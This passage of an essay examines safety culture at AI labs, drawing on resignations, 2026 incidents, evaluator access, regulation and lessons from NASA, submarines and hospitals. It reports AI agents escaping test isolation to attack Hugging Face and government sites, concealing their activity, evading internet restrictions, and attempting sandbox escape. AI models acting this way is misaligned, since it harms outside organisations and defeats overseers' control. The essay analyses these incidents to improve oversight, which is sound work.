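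Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company had gone from about 30 staff to 16 working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks). He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks. He could not speak for everyone who had left, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

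Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who headed its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions, but did not say which actions he meant. Jacob Coxon left in September and accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models.

Counting resignations would be a misleading way to measure safety culture, because some people resign over other issues. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) discusses Sharma's departure alongside those of two xAI co-founders and Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI largely over its plans for advertising. Manipulative advertising may be a serious problem, but it is weak evidence of whether engineers investigate strange test results.

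People who leave are also not a random sample of staff. Employees who are unhappy about safety have more reason to resign, and newspapers have more reason to publish their essays than those of someone who left for a better salary. Current employees who share these worries may keep quiet to protect their jobs, which biases the evidence in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

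The accounts are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo said that he had counselled Coxon before Coxon resigned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Both men may still be right, but agreement among critics is weaker evidence when they have talked to one another than when they reached the same view separately. The most useful testimony is therefore what others can check, such as Robinson's claim about hiring or Kokotajlo's numbers.

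How a company organises its safety staff is easier to observe but can be hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety work into research. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, told employees that safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in important decisions. Earlier involvement might help, since changing a design early is easier than stopping a launch, but the merger might also repeat a weakness that investigators found at NASA, where programmes funded the safety staff who checked them. It matters most whether safety staff can still delay a launch when the researchers want to go ahead.

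### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about the companies

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

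The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

One organisational cause was the unchecked assumption that the agents would stay isolated. The test was acceptable only if they did, so someone needed to confirm it while the test ran. Seventy thousand messages were ample evidence that they had not, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until a week after it ended, four days after the victim had announced it. Either the monitoring missed these signs or the people who could have stopped the test did not understand them in time. Boeing made a similar error when it relied on a poorly tested assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

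Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problem about three months later. Any engineer might misconfigure an evaluation, but the organisational failure was that Anthropic had no check that caught the error before a model reached somebody else's computers. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

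Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that OpenAI has deeper problems. If he is right, the similarity of their incidents is worrying, because a better culture did not stop Anthropic from trusting a test environment that was not sealed. But there are too few incidents to compare the companies' failure rates, and outsiders don't know how many risky tests each company ran.

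Outsiders also revealed some of the problems. The Los Angeles Times credits Transluce, a research group that tests AI models, with revealing that OpenAI agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had concealed their activity after gaining unauthorised access to government sites. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access tied to its systems, though a notification does not always mean an agent saw confidential information.

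Other facts are more favourable to OpenAI. It gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to its offices for six days to investigate the July incident, and METR published its findings. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic took much longer to disclose the problems that began in April. But a safeguard meant to contain an agent had failed again, only two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

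The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of a company's safety. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* claims that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but gives no source for the figure. Even an accurate total would combine failed attempts inside a test with real intrusions. The article also reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. A company that never ran this test would have no such unfavourable result to publish.

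Companies that disclose more incidents will tend to look worse. A more informative comparison would cover how long each company takes to notice an incident, how long it then takes to tell those affected, and whether its own staff or an outsider found the problem. A company could not improve its results on these measures just by looking less hard for problems.

### Whether AI companies are normalising deviance

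In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting towards disaster as NASA did before it lost Challenger. They study the Challenger accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the 737 MAX crashes. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and look for them in AI companies.

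| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI | How it compares with events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition forces people who urge caution to prove their case | Robinson describes constant haste, but OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release |
| False assurance from past success | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for | The July attack did visible harm, and OpenAI's chief executive called it the company's "most severe" incident |
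| Structural secrecy | Warnings from safety staff do not reach or influence the people who decide | OpenAI was slow to recognise its agents' attack, but the companies publish many of their models' known risks |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety rules | Companies still choose their evaluators, but there was little independent oversight to erode |

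The analogy is strongest for production pressure and for the habit of relying on past success. If a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, that is some evidence of its safety in those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor with new tools, just as 24 shuttle flights gave little information about a launch in freezing weather. Barkett and colleagues recommend that each generation of models have its own evidence of safety, independent of earlier models' deployment history.

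The analogy is weaker where it depends on people having departed from a rule. NASA had a clear standard for the O-rings and gradually stopped applying it, but AI companies have few mature standards to abandon. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that in AI a practice that would count as deviant elsewhere becomes the standard. That may be just as dangerous, but it is a different process and calls for a different remedy, because AI companies need to establish good rules before they can enforce them as NASA needed to.

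Some of the historical cases also fit imperfectly. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, and when a relief valve stuck open they could not tell what was happening in the reactor. This resembles the NASA case. But Boeing's mistake with MCAS was in the hazard analysis, much of which the regulator had delegated to Boeing's own employees. The company had not grown used to MCAS misfiring over many years.

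All three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations with these mechanisms avoid one. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This is evidence that they are common. But if they are common in industries that mostly operate without catastrophe, finding them in an AI company does not show that a catastrophe is near.

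The pauses and the cancelled release count against a simple version of the argument, because a company that had fully come to treat its failures as normal would have no reason to stop. They do not refute it, because an organisation can respond seriously to a dramatic fault and still get used to a familiar one. NASA, for example, grounded the shuttle for a cracked fuel duct while it was still coming to accept damaged O-rings.

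Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They concede that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation's structure stays the same.

They also propose a way to tell the two explanations apart. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety, and the rules should become clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the rules should become more permissive. Researchers could check this by coding the published revisions. The proposal is good, but a rival's launch often brings both competitive pressure and new information about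 what models can do, so the timing of a revision may not show why a company made it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety. They published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. They feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had chilled a culture in which people could disagree openly about safety.

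Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, the organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

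OpenAI denies this. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers' earlier posts give OpenAI some support. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated strong public criticism from them for at least a few weeks. But Korbak's complaint is about his contact with an outside investigator, not about posting opinions. Bot Mutiny also notes that no link has been reported between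 the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

It would help here to know whether a similar colleague would have done the same, which is James Reason's substitution test. Outsiders cannot apply the test without knowing what the researchers shared and what the procedures required, and OpenAI has said it generally keeps employment matters private. Its own staff may have the same difficulty. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who can't tell what sharing was allowed may now say less to outside investigators.

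### Outside grades and evaluators

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire sent to seven companies to collect evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems as capable as people.

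These grades reflect the panel's judgement and came a year before the incidents of 2026. They also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company can raise its grade by releasing a detailed policy, whether or not its staff follow it when a launch is close. Publishing incidents, however, harms a company's reputation.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see more, but their independence is uncertain. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI lacks the universal safety-testing standards that aviation and even restaurants have. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre and now works at Transluce, said that companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who would grade them. Stosz has an interest in the matter because his organisation does such evaluations, but a company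 that selects its examiner can avoid a strict one.

The same article quotes an analyst who thinks that AI companies' warnings about the technology are partly meant to impress investors before the companies go public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Motives are hard to establish, and a company can benefit from a warning that is true. Still, executives' statements about danger are weak evidence of a safety culture, because a company gives up far less by making them than by delaying a product.

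A confidential safety climate survey of all of a company's staff would reduce the bias of listening mainly to people who resign. An outside body would need to run it and publish the response rate, because the most worried employees, whose answers matter most, would not respond to a survey they distrusted. Repeating the survey would show whether answers changed after events such as the October dismissals. Employees may still misjudge safety if there are dangers that nobody in the company has noticed.

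## Whether AI companies can adopt a safety culture, and by what means

Organisations in other fields have tried to change how their staff handle safety, and a few have measured the results. AI companies can learn from these efforts which reforms changed how staff behaved and which mostly produced paperwork.

### Attempts in other fields

On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors had tried ultrasonic testing on 145 of them and found that 14% were substandard. If that sample was typical, about 400 of the joints were substandard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a US House committee in 2003 that the inspectors had worked on a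 "not-to-delay vessel" basis, which put the schedule ahead of the inspection.

The Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE 54 days after the accident. It covers only the parts that keep water out or help a flooding submarine surface. Nobody may certify such a part without "objective quality evidence", a record of a test, measurement or observation that someone else can verify. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes how the Navy also divided authority. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule, but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. A third office audits compliance.

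Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. Leveson found that in the following 48 years it lost none that was certified under its safety programme, SUBSAFE. (Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.) Losses had already fallen before SUBSAFE, to three in the 18 years after the Second World War, so some of the improvement had other causes. But even at that lower rate the Navy would have lost about eight submarines in 48 years, so the record is good evidence for the programme as a whole, though it does not show which part mattered most.

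Airlines needed a way to learn from one another's mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same error and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later, because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

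Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes this prevented, since there was no comparison group. But the scheme shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust whoever receives the reports.

Hospitals have better measurements. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) studied 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors in these units put catheters into large veins, which can let bacteria into the blood. The programme asked staff to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters patients no longer needed. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, and each unit received regular reports of its own infections. If a doctor skipped a step,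 colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

In Michigan, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. But the study had no control group. When England copied the programme, Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections were already falling at a similar rate in units that had not yet joined. The Michigan figures therefore probably overstate the programme's effect.

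Ontario's government pressed hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist and made them publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. Although the hospitals reported very high compliance, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications barely changed (3.86% before and 3.82% after).

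The Michigan units counted infections, while Ontario's hospitals counted completed checklists, which a team can fill in without paying attention. Michigan's staff could also interrupt a senior colleague, much as SUBSAFE's technical authority can refuse a manager who is in a hurry. The Navy and the Michigan units each dealt with a narrow hazard and checked results that were hard to fake. But the two hospital studies are hard to compare, because deaths after surgery have many more causes than catheter infections. The Ontario result is also compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to a fifth. In an earlier study of eight hospitals that had chosen to take part, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% with a similar checklist.

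### Why AI may be a harder case

David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) gives several reasons why AI companies may struggle to do what the Navy did. People in AI disagree about what the risks are. The field is young and took its norms from universities, where few researchers consider the dangers of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. The worst harms are rare, lie mostly in the future and would fall largely on people outside the company, so staff do not get the regular reminders that keep a pilot careful. Routines such as checklists reinforce safety culture in other fields, but many AI risks do not fit a routine. Companies also put profit first and seldom hire people who care about safety culture.

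Some of these obstacles look smaller than they did in 2023. Several agents have now escaped from tests, so staff no longer have to imagine it happening. Companies can also agree that an agent must stay inside its test environment without agreeing about human extinction. SUBSAFE likewise began with flooding and left most other ways of losing a submarine to other programmes. A checklist can catch errors such as a misconfigured evaluation, though not a model that hides its intentions.

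A field does not have to be old to adopt a safety culture. The Navy's first nuclear submarine had put to sea only eight years before Thresher sank. Staff do not have to share the danger either, since the doctors in Michigan did not catch their patients' infections. Shared professional norms may also be forming in AI. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in July calling for a mechanism to slow development.

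Competition is harder to dismiss as an obstacle, because an AI company that delays a product for safety checks could lose customers to a rival. The Navy owned its submarines and did not face that risk when it spent another month inspecting pipes. Manheim also warns that audits and standards turn into box-ticking when the people who apply them do not care about safety. He still sees some use in auditing a careless company, because the audit can make the carelessness public.

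### Authority to stop work

If any engineer can halt a risky test, the company doesn't depend on a senior manager noticing the problem in time. The engineer also doesn't have to prove the danger first, which Thiokol's engineers could not do on the night before Challenger's launch.

The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can stop work, but the public accounts describe decisions by the companies' leaders. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, when the danger of continuing was obvious.

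Anthropic's delay in the autumn is more unusual because no accident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

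Outsiders cannot easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. In its October filing to sell shares, the company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The article concedes that a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. Anthropic kept releasing products for customers, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

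Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

The wait would slow research by much less than 14 days. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. Working with the old model for two more weeks would then set them back about two days, and a 90-day wait would set them back about 15. The rule is more useful for giving people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Two weeks is short for that, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Since the company decides what counts as safety work, a team in a hurry could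 relabel its project to qualify.

A company can also keep a right to stop work in its handbook while quietly penalising people who use it. An outside examiner would want to know how often junior staff had used the right, how often managers had overruled them, and what later happened to the careers of those who used it.

### Incident and near-miss reporting

AI companies can learn from each other's near misses, as TWA could have learned from United's. Several of the 2026 incidents began with a test environment that was not properly sealed, so a prompt, specific warning might have led another company to check its own test environments.

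AI companies already share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that he saw no need for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data.

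These arrangements help companies warn one another, but they do not give engineers the neutral recipient for reports and the protection from punishment that NASA gives pilots. The dismissals at OpenAI make that protection more important.

A company can follow a reporting rule and still obscure what went wrong by describing the incident in harmless terms. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The description matters because a misconfiguration calls for a better checklist, while misaligned goals may require retraining the model. A reporting system should therefore collect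 the logs as well as the company's explanation.

### A safety function independent of release schedules

Safety staff who report to the head of a product have to argue against their own manager's deadline. NASA's safety offices had this problem, which SUBSAFE avoids by having a separate technical authority.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a board committee would oversee safety and could delay a release. The committee is partly independent, but it learns about problems mainly from the staff it oversees. Among those staff, OpenAI has reduced independence by merging safety work into research. The two arrangements are compatible if people close to the research find problems early and someone outside it makes the final decision.

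A company could most easily evade independent safety oversight by giving the committee power only over public releases. That power would not have covered the test behind the Hugging Face attack. An independent safety function would also have to approve risky training runs, internal use and evaluations, and it would need enough staff to do so without causing delays that lead people to bypass it.

### Hiring from safety-critical industries

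People who have certified aircraft or run reactors can recognise a weak hazard analysis, and they are used to colleagues asking for hazard analyses. Robinson says he never met such a person at OpenAI, which suggests that hiring them would be a real change.

The Ontario study is a reason not to expect too much from borrowed safety practices. Surgeons took the checklist from aviation without the system of training, simulators and investigations that supports it there. Similarly, an AI company that hired a few reactor engineers and gave them no authority could end up with hazard registers in its files and no other change. A company serious about adopting a safety culture would let these engineers refuse approval, and pair them with researchers who understand how models fail.

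### Outside evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Staff would find it harder to drop an inconvenient commitment if evaluators working alongside them could make that public. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI followed.

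In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, employee-level access to its models. They received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise and must not hold shares in the company.

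Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the top level of access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

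Anthropic asked METR to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November, reports that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would help others go faster, and that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

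The reason given for the redactions is plausible, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR could state its conclusions freely and list what was missing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the commitment has not entirely survived "contact with reality". He thinks the companies are doing something valuable but withholding part of the access they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

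Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticise the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades, while six people at an AI company could spend most of their time just reading what its staff produce. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR cannot force Anthropic to fix anything. Even legal authority may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly.

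### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show how they comply by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

In that chapter, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists examples of what would indicate one:

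- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about risk;
- people who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports;
- the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year;
- it does not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

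This is more concrete than most definitions of safety culture. But the items are only examples, and a company could choose the easy ones. Emailing a policy to staff once a year is like completing Ontario's checklist. Data on the use of reporting channels and survey results are closer to Michigan's infection counts, as long as someone independent collects them.

The code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

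California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would fall outside these categories, although developers can learn from them before serious harm occurs.

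SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on its reports every quarter. The protection may not cover an engineer in another department who notices a problem. The law also does not include outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients it names, which could matter in a dispute like Korbak's.

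Companies have responded to these laws with new documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the California and EU rules. Its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework, which Calvin criticises for having no binding provisions on models used internally. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A regulator who wants to influence the culture would need to examine the documents that staff actually use.

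Amodei now wants stronger law, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules on the pace of development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the plan would let the government block a model it judged unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Critics quoted in the article think the plan would still permit the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers can specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game.

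### Whether competition makes reform impossible

A careful company may lose customers, investors and staff to a careless one, which would then supply the world's most powerful models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in September that the company might slow down, perhaps with others, but that some competitors might not agree. PYMNTS reported OpenAI's August pause alongside Meta's decision to speed up.

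Anthropic's handling of its own promises is an example of this pressure. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to hold back models that were too dangerous for its safeguards, and to define the next level of risk, including the warning signs, before training a model at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without fully keeping the second promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision.

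In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the larger commitment. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if an equally capable and less careful rival carries on. But a rule that applies only to the leader gives every company a reason to say that it is not clearly ahead. Barkett and colleagues also proposed that rules becoming more permissive in response to competitors are a sign of deviance becoming normal, and this change fits that pattern.

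The November delay, however, shows that a company can hold back despite competition, since no rule forced Anthropic to slow down. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. But competition makes such restraint hard to rely on, particularly now that Anthropic has public shareholders, and a company that delays voluntarily can end the delay whenever it chooses.

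Amodei answers the objection with the idea of a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. OpenAI's matching promise on embedded evaluators is some evidence for this. It is weaker evidence about practices that delay progress by months, because rivals have more reason not to copy those, even if recruits admire them.

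After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies with nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which teams of their experienced staff inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that each company feared a disaster at a badly run plant would turn the public against all of them. Chief executives saw how their plants compared, and poor ratings could raise a company's insurance costs. AI companies have a similar shared interest, since one serious accident could bring strict regulation on them all. But most of the electricity companies were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, and a federal regulator could close a plant whose operator ignored its peers.

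Competition makes some reforms harder to adopt than others. A confidential reporting channel, an annual survey or a check that a test environment is sealed costs little and barely delays a launch, so a company that lacks them cannot reasonably blame its rivals. Long pauses and a veto over training runs can make a company lose its lead. For reforms like these, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, while Amodei wants governments to impose the standards.

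## How an assurance case is built

An assurance case sets out an organisation's reasoning about safety as claims, arguments and evidence. A small invented example, based on a real hazard, shows how these fit together. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *CARE* that language models increasingly summarise medical records but can leave out medically important information.

Suppose a hospital wants to give its emergency doctors a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records. If a record lists a penicillin allergy and the summary leaves it out, a doctor who relies on the summary could prescribe penicillin and kill the patient. The hospital decides that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries may contain such an omission. It has to defend this limit separately, because a case can show that the tool meets the limit without showing that the limit is strict enough.

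### The top claim

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The top claim is the one that the rest of the case supports:

> When doctors in this hospital's emergency department use the summary tool, it omits a recorded drug allergy from fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries.

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) analyse each claim as an object with a property in an environment. Here the object is the tool, the property is its omission rate and the environment is the emergency department. "The summary tool is safe" would be much harder to check, because the environment is missing and the property is vague.

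Engineers usually draw the case as a tree with the main claim at the top. Arguments connect each claim to the subclaims or evidence below it, and each comes with a written explanation of why the claim follows. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every branch to end in evidence, an explicit assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a doubt that the developers have openly accepted.

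### The five argument steps

In a traditional assurance case, an argument step can take any form. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) allows only five forms. The allergy case uses all five, and the table shows it from the top claim down to the evidence.

| Step | What it does | What it leads to in the allergy case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a claim more precise | Version 1 of the tool omits an allergy from fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries of records that contain one |
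| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Fewer than 0.5 per 1,000 omit an allergy that is on the record's allergy list, and fewer than 0.5 per 1,000 omit one that is only in the doctors' notes |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Both limits hold for version 1 under the conditions of the hospital's test |
| Calculation | Works out a value in a claim from other values | Version 1 omitted no allergy from 6,000 test summaries |
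| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to the evidence for it | The test report |

The concretion counts only patients who have a recorded allergy. If three-quarters of patients had none, the tool could omit an allergy from nearly 4 in 1,000 of the other patients' summaries and still satisfy the original wording. The team must also define an omission. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a summary can change the clinical meaning of a record while remaining fluent and largely accurate. The team therefore counts changing "severe reaction to penicillin" to "may not tolerate penicillin" as an omission.

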